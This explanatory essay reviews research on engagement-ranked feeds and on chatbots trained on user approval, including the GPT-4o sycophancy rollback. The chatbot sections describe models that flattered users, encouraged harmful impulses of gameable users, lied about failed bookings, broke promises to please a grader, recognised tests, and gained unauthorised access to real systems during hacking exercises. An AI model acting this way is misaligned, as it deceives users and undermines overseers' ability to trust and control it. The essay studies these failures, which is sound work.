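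Writers respond to what a ranking rewards, which may not be what its designers intended. In 2018 Facebook gave more weight to comments and reshares, hoping to encourage conversation among friends. Internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021 described publishers and political parties in Europe shifting towards outrage because it now spread further. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had to drop a classifier for nuance because it mostly detected long comments. On a live platform, people seeking an audience would have discovered this within weeks and begun to pad their posts. They would also invent personal stories if a classifier rewarded them.

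Platform-wide adoption could therefore make the benefits either larger or smaller than in the trials. The social effects Stray describes are plausible, but no experiment has compared them with the effects of gaming.

### Why platforms keep engagement ranking

Revenue is the most obvious reason platforms keep ranking for engagement. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm keeps people more engaged than a chronological feed does, and advertisers pay for attention. Meta's revenue was about $164 billion in 2024, so losing even 1% would cost it about $1.6 billion a year. In November 2020 the *New York Times* reported that Facebook had trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and tested demoting them. The test worked, but people opened Facebook less often, and the company settled for a weaker version that avoided this drop.

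Platforms sometimes give up engagement. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that showing fewer viral videos had reduced time on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day, about 5%. Facebook also temporarily changed its ranking around the 2020 election, as part of the emergency measures that Bagchi and colleagues studied. Companies seem most willing to accept lower engagement when they expect it to protect the business later, or when a crisis makes leaving the ranking alone look worse.

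Some changes may not hurt a platform's business in the long run. In *Ranking by engagement and non-engagement signals* (2025), Tom Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ranking at large platforms, reviewed public evidence from the industry. They concluded that adding quality measures and survey answers can keep more users over time than ranking by engagement alone, though it often lowers engagement in the short run. If so, companies already have a commercial reason to make some of the changes, as Vendrov and Nixon thought they might. That reason is weakest for changes aimed at effects on society, because a user who becomes a little less hostile towards Republicans is not obviously more likely to come back.

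Companies also lack a measure they could use to guide ranking decisions. A platform can log everyone's clicks automatically, but it has to ask people how they feel about the other party. In a simple comparison of two groups, reliably detecting a change of 0.027 SD would take about 22,000 survey answers in each group. Ranking teams run many tests at a time and usually want an answer within weeks. In practice, companies decide what to release based on the measures that respond quickly, even if their managers care about the slower ones.

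Any replacement also makes a company answerable for a judgement it could previously attribute to its users. If Meta demoted "opposition to bipartisanship", many voters would object that refusing to compromise is a legitimate position, and politicians whose posts lost reach would accuse it of censorship. Bridging leaves the judgement to people on both sides, which makes it look more neutral, but it favours whatever is already uncontroversial, so a campaign for an unpopular minority would do badly.

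Letting users choose among feeds from different providers would avoid that responsibility. William S suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum that the bottleneck might be a lack of new organisations applying what is already known, rather than a shortage of research. Members of Stray's team are now building GreenEarth, open-source tools for creating and using such feeds on Bluesky and related apps. It will show whether people choose a healthier feed when one is available. But it will reach only users who look for it, who are probably not the people with the worst feeds.

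### What the law can require

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user, but it does not specify what should replace personalized ranking. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users make that choice permanent, after the campaign group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed. Meta said it would appeal. China has required services to let users turn off personalized recommendations since March 2022.

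An off switch protects people who dislike being profiled, but it usually gives them a chronological feed or a list of popular items, not any of the rankings in these trials. The Act's duty to reduce risks is broader, and the European Commission is invoking it against TikTok and Meta. Trials like Stray's could help regulators enforce this duty, since a company can hardly claim that no alternative exists when outsiders have run five. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data from the largest platforms, which might let them study ranking changes on phones.

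In the United States, states have concentrated on children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving anyone under 18 a feed based on their personal data unless a parent consents. California passed a similar law the same year. The First Amendment makes it harder to regulate feeds for adults. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects posts by its own standards, but it expressly left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to what users do. Restrictions on pure engagement ranking might therefore survive in court. A law that required bridging or the demotion of hostile posts would probably fail, because it would require companies to favour some speech over other speech.

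### Shah's objection

Shah gave several examples of how a well-meant change to a feed could backfire. One was that a bridging feed might stop recommending news and politics, because they nearly always divide people, and leave the public ignorant. Another was that people who could instruct their feed in plain words might use it to look for proof that their opponents are terrible, and end up more polarized than before.

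The trials allow a partial test. The direction of the effect was predictable for the outcome their designers had chosen in advance. All five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge moved polarization in the intended direction, though only two did so significantly, and both halves of the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues came out as expected. Shah's story about ignorance did not come true over six months, since neither bridging ranking detectably changed what people knew about the news.

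On other outcomes, Shah's caution looks justified. Two rankings unintentionally made people's experiences worse. Challenging Stereotypes was meant to correct exaggerated beliefs about opponents, but people who saw it came to think their opponents slightly more supportive of violence, by 0.072 SD. That result is significant only at the 10% level and could easily be chance, but it shows no sign of the intended improvement. In the simulated feeds of *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, a bridging algorithm reduced emotional partisan content but also led people to underestimate how common some of it was. The six-month trial is also discouraging for anyone who wants to make users happier. Its wellbeing estimate rules out an average gain of more than about 0.03 SD, which is half the effect of five extra weeks away from Facebook.

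The value of changing a ranking also depends on which problem the change targets. Affective polarization is easy to measure, but political scientists disagree about whether it leads to violence or weakens support for democracy, and Stray and colleagues found no change in support for violence. People who think anger at the other party is deserved may not see less of it as an improvement. Shah had also noticed that people who study recommenders closely tend to see problems, but different ones from those the public imagines. A change meant to stop teenagers from receiving one self-harm video after another would address a clearer problem, and its benefit would be less disputed, but none of these trials included anyone under 18.

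Shah also asked why altruists should expect to do better than the companies' own staff, who have the data and the engineers. One answer is that staff have little reason to look for effects their employers don't measure. Stray's team, without a round of user testing, found a ranking that reduced polarization and increased time on X. But it spent more than $400,000 on recruitment alone, for a test that a platform could run on its own users at little extra cost. The team also had no power to keep the new ranking in place. In February 2025 it began removing the extension, and participants went back to their previous feeds.

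## The same failure in chatbots trained on user approval

Chatbots write their own replies rather than choosing among other people's posts, as rankers do, but companies train both partly on how users react. Chatbots therefore offer the strongest case that lessons from feeds apply to frontier models. In the main example, from April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered people so heavily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when that makes its replies less accurate or harms the users' interests.

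### From a thumbs-up to a changed chatbot

ChatGPT lets users give its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A common way to train on such ratings has four steps:

1. The company collects conversations along with the ratings users gave.
2. Engineers use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a person would approve of a given reply.
3. The chatbot writes several replies to a prompt, and the reward model scores each one.
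4. The training program adjusts the chatbot so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring replies, and the cycle repeats with new prompts.

Approval is usually only one part of the reward. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company also lists correctness, helpfulness and safety, and explains that the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes how the model behaves. A version with only two signals would be

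reward = q + w × a

Here q is a measure of quality, a is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, and w is a weight that staff choose. Suppose a user asks the chatbot to assess a weak business plan. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | q | a | Reward if w = 0 | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Flattering | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.40 |

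Once w passes 0.75, training favours the flattering reply, although it still scores lower on quality. X's ranking score has the same form, a weighted sum of predicted reactions. Both kinds of company also run A/B tests on small groups of users before releasing a new version to everyone.

Staff at X can reorder its feed immediately by editing a weight. A reward model, by contrast, shapes a chatbot during training, and the resulting habits remain until the company retrains the chatbot or restores an older version. In this respect, the chatbot is more like the people who write for a feed than the ranker, because those people learn what the ranking rewards and produce more of it.

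A thumbs-up is also a more deliberate judgement than a click, though the Copenhagen experiment showed that people can misjudge what helps them even when someone asks them.

### Simulated users who could be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training on approval could go. Carroll and co-author Anca Dragan had earlier simulated preference shifts in recommenders. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained for safety, and had other language models play the users. After each round, they trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, using a method that learns directly from the ratings instead of through a reward model.

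The simulated users wanted help in four settings. In one, they told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds. In another, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool always failed. The chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking, because users could not see the error and disliked being told about it. In the other two settings, it learned to play down the risks of harmful choices and to endorse extreme political views.

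At first, every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by reducing the share of gameable users. Notes about each user's character suggested that they were either gullible and dependent on the chatbot, or independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage their worst impulses, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the notes did not describe these users as gullible. Among a billion users, 2% would be 20 million people, though nobody knows what share of real users are gameable.

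Companies also use ratings from paid reviewers, who are harder to target in this way. A chatbot usually has no information about the reviewer who will judge its reply, whereas a user's messages reveal a good deal about that user.

The team tried two safeguards. One mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, though they improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks. The other used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users could be manipulated into giving approval, the manipulative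 therapy chatbot scored the same on these tests as the original model.

Like the recommender simulations, the study builds in the weakness that the system learns to exploit. Williams and colleagues concede that one of the four settings is unrealistic, and they did not test real users. Their argument requires only that a small minority of people reward harmful replies, which is plausible. They also found more harmful behaviour in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. But when they tried to train for approval over as many as ten turns of conversation, training became unstable and produced no significant extra harm. The study therefore supports the fear that systems exploit people for an immediate reward, but adds little support to the fear that they will manipulate people gradually for a later one.

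### OpenAI's update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing its update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By the company's account, the new version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

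The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, much as a higher w reduces the influence of q in the example above. The company called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much the ratings contributed on their own.

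OpenAI's tests had not stopped the release. The new model did well in automatic evaluations, and people in the A/B test liked it, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the evaluations and the A/B test instead. The *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for a report summarized in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. It reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and that the company overruled the team because A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. Ranking teams also tend to favor measures that give quick results.

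In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. These changes did not include giving up user ratings as a training signal.

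The trouble began before the April update. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the *Times* investigation.

### Models tuned to win an audience

Companies can also train models to please people other than the user, such as shoppers or voters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news articles. For each task, 20 simulated people compared two versions, and the researchers trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's stated reasons. The table shows how often another AI model flagged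 the output as harmful before and after that variant of training.

| Flagged behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Unsafe encouragement in social posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
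| Disinformation in social posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The study's best-known result, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the same task, Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but these figures come from two different ways of training Llama. The abstract's election figures come from two different models.

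When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits, populism and misrepresentation rose again. On average, disinformation in campaigns did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches 56.2% of the time, so the gains with a simulated audience carried over to humans, at least for sales. The experiment is fair evidence that competing for approval can make a model less honest, but weak evidence that the effect is usually large. Feeds and chatbots are also merging. A model that writes social media posts for engagement learns whatever a ranker rewards, faster than a human writer could.

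### What sycophancy does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects users. They gave 11 leading models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. The team then had 800 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with an AI that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to return to it.

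Longer exposure has had small effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. People who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent as much time with others. In a separate study, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

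The main evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They tested 1,500 people on 30 economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided with or without advice from an AI. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. Even so, its advice brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to push them apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic had a weaker effect, but it still left people no further apart than they were without AI advice.

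These results conflict less than they appear to. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic AI with no AI. Slanted advice can be worse than frank advice but better than none, because it contains some facts and counterarguments the person had not considered. Apologizing to a friend is also very different from dividing money between investments, and people may be more open to flattery about their own conduct.

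The studies also suggest a limit to how much sycophancy people want. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an unmodified model with versions instructed to be objective or sycophantic. When simulated users repeatedly challenged its answers, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified one. Yet participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying, and the sycophantic versions scored no better than the unmodified one. This pattern would give companies little reason to make their chatbots either more flattering or franker than they are now.

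*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations with "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk of distorting what users believe, value or do, received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations overall. The comparison cannot show how the same users would have rated a better reply, but it suggests that training on such ratings without correcting for this would reward some of the most worrying conversations.

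These experiments provide little evidence about the severe cases that have made headlines, in which people developed delusions or killed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot. Averages can hide such cases, just as they can hide any harm that feeds do to vulnerable teenagers.

### Advertising, usage targets and companions

Commercial pressure on chatbots increasingly resembles the pressure on feeds. The Decoder, citing the *Times* investigation, reported that in October 2025, half a year after the rollback, OpenAI's product head declared a "Code Orange" over competition. The new GPT-5 was not connecting with users emotionally, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

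ChatGPT began to carry advertisements in February 2026. By October it had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and said that advertisements help pay for the free version. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief put the rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, though it was $2 billion before the holiday season.

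OpenAI uses separate systems to select advertisements and write replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). That makes ChatGPT less likely to recommend a product because an advertiser paid. But advertising still gives OpenAI a reason to keep people talking for longer, as it does for companies that run feeds.

Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, are the closest match to an engagement-ranked feed. In 2023 Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, which runs a companion app, described training a reward model on signs of user engagement. Their chatbot drafts several replies and sends the highest-scoring one, so it ranks candidates for each user as a feed does. In A/B tests this made conversations up to 70% longer.

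It is unclear whether companion chatbots leave people worse off. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes a four-week randomized trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the assigned type of chatbot interaction had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), earlier use of companion chatbots did not significantly predict later wellbeing once the researchers accounted for how people had felt at the start.

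### What the quick reversal shows

Someone who doubts that feeds hold lessons for frontier models could point out that OpenAI began to reverse its mistake four days after the release started. X, by contrast, already knew that its reply predictor was promoting ragebait before it changed the weights. Evidence from the wider market is also mildly reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

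But the failure OpenAI caught was easy to see, because the update changed ChatGPT's behaviour for a large share of its users at once and many of them noticed. A chatbot that misled only the 2% of people who rewarded it for doing so, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, would produce few complaints and might pass the sycophancy tests that OpenAI has since added. OpenAI also restored the previous version after its safeguards had failed, and the emails of March 2025 show that there were already problems before the update. The episode is good evidence that a developer can quickly undo an obvious mistake, but much weaker evidence that developers would notice a subtle one or give up a profitable one.

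### Whether recommender research predicted it

Research on this failure in chatbots builds on earlier research on feeds. Williams and colleagues published their warning about thumbs-up data five months before OpenAI's update. They cited work on recommenders by Krueger, by Kasirzadeh and Evans, and by Carroll as forerunners. They also noted that companies already train recommenders on feedback from live or simulated users, and they expected similar commercial incentives to shape how companies train language models.

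However, researchers had reached the central point by studying only language models. By 2023, Ethan Perez, Mrinank Sharma and their colleagues had shown that chatbots tend to agree with users and that human raters can favour agreement over truth. Anyone who knew those results could have predicted that training on thumbs-up data might make a chatbot more sycophantic.

The episode also fits only some of the warnings from recommender research. It is an example of optimizing an incomplete measure, and perhaps of people rewarding things they would not endorse on reflection. Russell made the more alarming claim that systems learn to change people so as to get more reward from them later. The episode provides no evidence that a deployed chatbot has done this, because rewarding GPT-4o for replies that people liked immediately is enough to explain it.

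A lack of research did not cause the mistake either. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company released the update despite its testers' doubts.

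## What carries over to frontier models and what does not

Vendrov and Nixon expected recommender research to contribute much more than a warning about user ratings. In 2019 they named five technical problems shared by recommender alignment and AGI alignment, and guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the whole AGI alignment problem, though they could imagine the true figure being 0.1% or 90%. Developers of frontier models now have partial answers to all five problems, so we can check where those answers came from.

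### Five shared problems and their record

A system is robust to attack if it keeps working when someone gives it inputs chosen to make it fail. Vendrov and Nixon thought there was no better test of this than a feed, whose attackers include intelligence agencies with more resources than any company's own testers have. But the main methods for making chatbots robust came from other fields. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it, grew out of image recognition, where Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system on its owner's behalf, came from the armed forces and computer security. Chatbots also gained hundreds of millions of users and many attackers, so feeds lost the advantage Vendrov and Nixon saw in them as a test.

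Language models now help to defend recommenders. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies, including one of LoRec, a system that uses a language model to estimate how likely each account is to be fraudulent and gives suspicious accounts less weight in the recommender's training. But a recommender that reads text can also be attacked through text, since a seller can subtly reword a product description to move the product up the ranking. Chatbots that read web pages have much the same weakness, so a defence developed for either system might help the other.

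Vendrov and Nixon's second hope was that AI would learn human values from language. People convey more per second by speaking or writing than by clicking, and they may learn their own values partly from stories, myths and holy books. Vendrov and Nixon were right that language would matter, but it mattered in chatbots rather than feeds. The models behind chatbots learned a great deal about what people approve of by predicting huge amounts of text. Developers then began to write down what they wanted from the models. In 2022 Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. Engagement rankers learn from likes and replies, so they had no similar method for chatbot developers to borrow. Researchers did use language models to rate posts in recent feed experiments. Language models also make it much easier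 to build the recommender that Vendrov and Nixon imagined, which would take instructions in plain words.

Careful human judgements are expensive, so developers need methods that learn a lot from a few of them. Vendrov and Nixon wanted to study this problem on feeds, where feedback is plentiful and concerns people's real lives, instead of in toy settings such as the physics simulator MuJoCo. But the method that prevailed came from toy settings. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements of which of two short clips looked better. They trained a reward model on the judgements and used it in place of the human. OpenAI later used this method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make GPT-3 follow instructions. RLHF usually turns comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which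 Tournesol also uses. The model comes from a 1952 statistics paper, so neither field got it from the other.

Google has since tried to bring RLHF from chatbots to feeds. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) describes how a team from Google DeepMind and YouTube used the Gemini language model on a short-video platform with billions of users. Given two of a viewer's interests, the model suggests a new one. When the team trained it against a reward model in the usual way, the share of its answers in the required format fell from over 99% to 2% after 5,000 steps, and it kept suggesting words that the reward model scored highly, such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys".

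The team then left the suggesting model unchanged and trained a second one, which they call the alignment model, to score its suggestions. The first model now generates five times as many suggestions as before, and the platform keeps the highest-scoring ones. This worked, and the platform adopted it. However, the alignment model learned from how often viewers watched what the system had suggested, and the team measured "user satisfaction" by watch activity and the number of active users. The platform used a technique from alignment research to predict engagement better.

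Communication, in Vendrov and Nixon's sense, includes explaining decisions and finding out what users really want. Most of the progress here also came outside feeds. Researchers learned to interpret neural networks by studying image classifiers and then language models, and chatbots can ask clarifying questions because developers train them to hold conversations. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers recommenders that use these abilities to justify their choices in plain language and let users correct them by talking. A fluent justification may still be false, because language models make things up, and the stated reason may not match the calculation that ranked a post first. With a formula like X's, staff can see which predicted reactions raised a post's score. Developers can rarely explain as directly why a frontier model did something.

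The case for learning from feeds is strongest in the study of human factors, such as people's biases and how well they know their own minds. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in a 2019 essay that AI safety needs social scientists. Vendrov and Nixon agreed, but thought researchers could learn as much from real feeds as from laboratory studies. Research on recommenders did produce evidence about the gap between what people click on and what they value, and the team that simulated manipulative chatbots drew on it. Methods for finding agreement between opposing groups have also carried over. In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on through Polis, an online consultation tool. Like Community Notes, Polis identifies statements that people in different camps support. But Polis is not a recommender, and the experiment was small.

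Some researchers have worked in both fields, but not always in the order Vendrov and Nixon hoped. Leike, for example, co-wrote the 2017 robot paper three years before his paper with Krueger and Maharaj on hidden incentives in recommenders.

Work on feeds therefore helped noticeably with only one of the five problems. This counts against the practice-ground claim, but less than it might seem, because hardly anyone tried the plan. If a thousand researchers had worked on feeds, instead of fewer than a hundred, they might have produced methods that frontier developers would have adopted. The stronger reason to doubt the claim is that feeds have lost their main advantage. In 2019, when most alignment researchers had only toy environments, feeds offered real users and quick feedback, but researchers can now get both from frontier models.

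### Recommenders built from language models

If recommenders turn into language models, the question of transfer changes because the two fields will be working on the same kind of system. X's ranker already uses a design adapted from Grok, and other companies have gone further. *GenRec* (Li, 2026) describes a ranker that Netflix built on its own language model. Engineers describe members and titles in text, then train the model further on ranking data and reward signals, aiming to serve both "business requirements and long-term member satisfaction". In a large A/B test, it did better than Netflix's existing ranker despite learning from far fewer labelled examples.

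Meta has borrowed language models' way of producing sequences. A traditional ranker scores each video separately, but the system in *LIGE-GR* (2026), which Meta tested on Instagram Reels and Facebook Video, generates and evaluates whole lists. The difference matters for preference shifts. In the earlier example of conspiracy and cooking videos, a ranker that scored one video at a time never gave up clicks on the first video to get more overall. A system that compares lists could find that trade-off, but only if its evaluator had learned how the first video affects the second, and one list covers minutes of scrolling, not months. Even so, optimizing lists is a step towards the planning that Shah thought recommenders lacked.

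Neither design specifies what the system should optimize for. Meta says one advantage of LIGE-GR is that it works with the company's existing value functions, the formulas that turn predictions into a ranking. A company can therefore install a much more capable recommender and keep the old goal.

Cost may also slow the change. Google's video system avoids running a language model for every viewer by computing and storing suggestions in advance. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) lists expense as a drawback of many recommenders built on language models. These recommenders may not be more accurate, either. *Is Serving-Time Language-Model Inference Necessary for Recommendation?* (Chen, He and Zeng, 2026) describes a recommender that prepares information about the meaning of items beforehand but runs no language model when it makes a recommendation. On Amazon reviews of beauty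 products, toys and sports goods, it had the highest average score in all 12 comparisons. It found up to 15.2% more of the relevant items in its top ten than a rival that generates recommendations with a language model. These are small academic datasets, so the result may not hold for a video feed.

To the extent that recommender systems and language models merge, methods for making a language model follow a written goal should apply to feeds almost directly. That is a reason to expect frontier alignment work to help feeds, whereas Vendrov and Nixon planned for work on feeds to help frontier alignment. These methods would not resolve the conflict between platforms and users over what the goal should be.

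### Pursuing the grader's approval

Other problems in frontier models have little counterpart in feeds. Several arise because a frontier model can reason about its own situation, including who is scoring it and why. X's ranker predicts replies and likes and has no representation of the company or its engineers.

Developers train frontier models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that an automated grader scores, for instance by running tests on a program the model has written. A model might learn from this to do what users and developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader will reward. These lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want, so they are hard to tell apart. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found a way to distinguish them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive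 Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

They changed what a model believed about the grader. First, they generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, from an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks. For a feature of style such as double quotation marks, they calculated

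gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is the share of programs with double quotation marks when the model believes that the grader wants them and users don't. R₂ is the share when it believes the reverse. If R₁ is greater than R₂, the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to give the grader and users opposite preferences, because a model that learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks might use them because it believes users like them too.

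The team tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but did poorly with a model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each version, covering three style features, six pairs of authorities and both directions. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other authorities changed little. The growth was clear on some tasks but doubtful on others.

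The wrong quotation marks harm nobody, so the team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping its word and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the model had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The last column, calculated from these percentages, shows how many times higher the odds of a broken promise were under the first belief.

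| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected to score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The versions tested had no safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents may also have had side effects. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

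Models that have learned to cheat seem more sensitive to the grader. Højmark and colleagues compared ordinary open models with copies that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. The effect varied a great deal between models. On one feature of style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating copy, but only 2 and 15 for the two versions of Kimi K2.5.

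A model that seeks approval in general is harder to correct than an engagement ranker. If developers penalize it for lying, it may learn that graders check for lies in that situation and still seek approval everywhere else. Such a model, like a sycophantic chatbot, resembles the people who write for a feed more than the ranker, so research on how writers game a ranking may be more useful here than research on rankers.

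### Tests, long tasks and work that people cannot check

Frontier models can also often recognise a test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues published, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model recognises the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, raised this as its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Feeds don't have this problem. X's ranker scores a post the same way whether or not a researcher is recording the screen, which is why audits by browser extension work.

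Frontier models also work for hours on tasks with many steps, which gives them chances to cheat that a ranker never has. Højmark and colleagues recount that METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Some models have exceeded their instructions in ways that affected outsiders. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

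Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. These cases are better evidence of recklessness in pursuing a task than of hostile aims, and the configuration error makes them harder to interpret. Still, a ranker can only order posts, so no feed could have failed in this way. Frontier models have also sometimes acted to avoid oversight.

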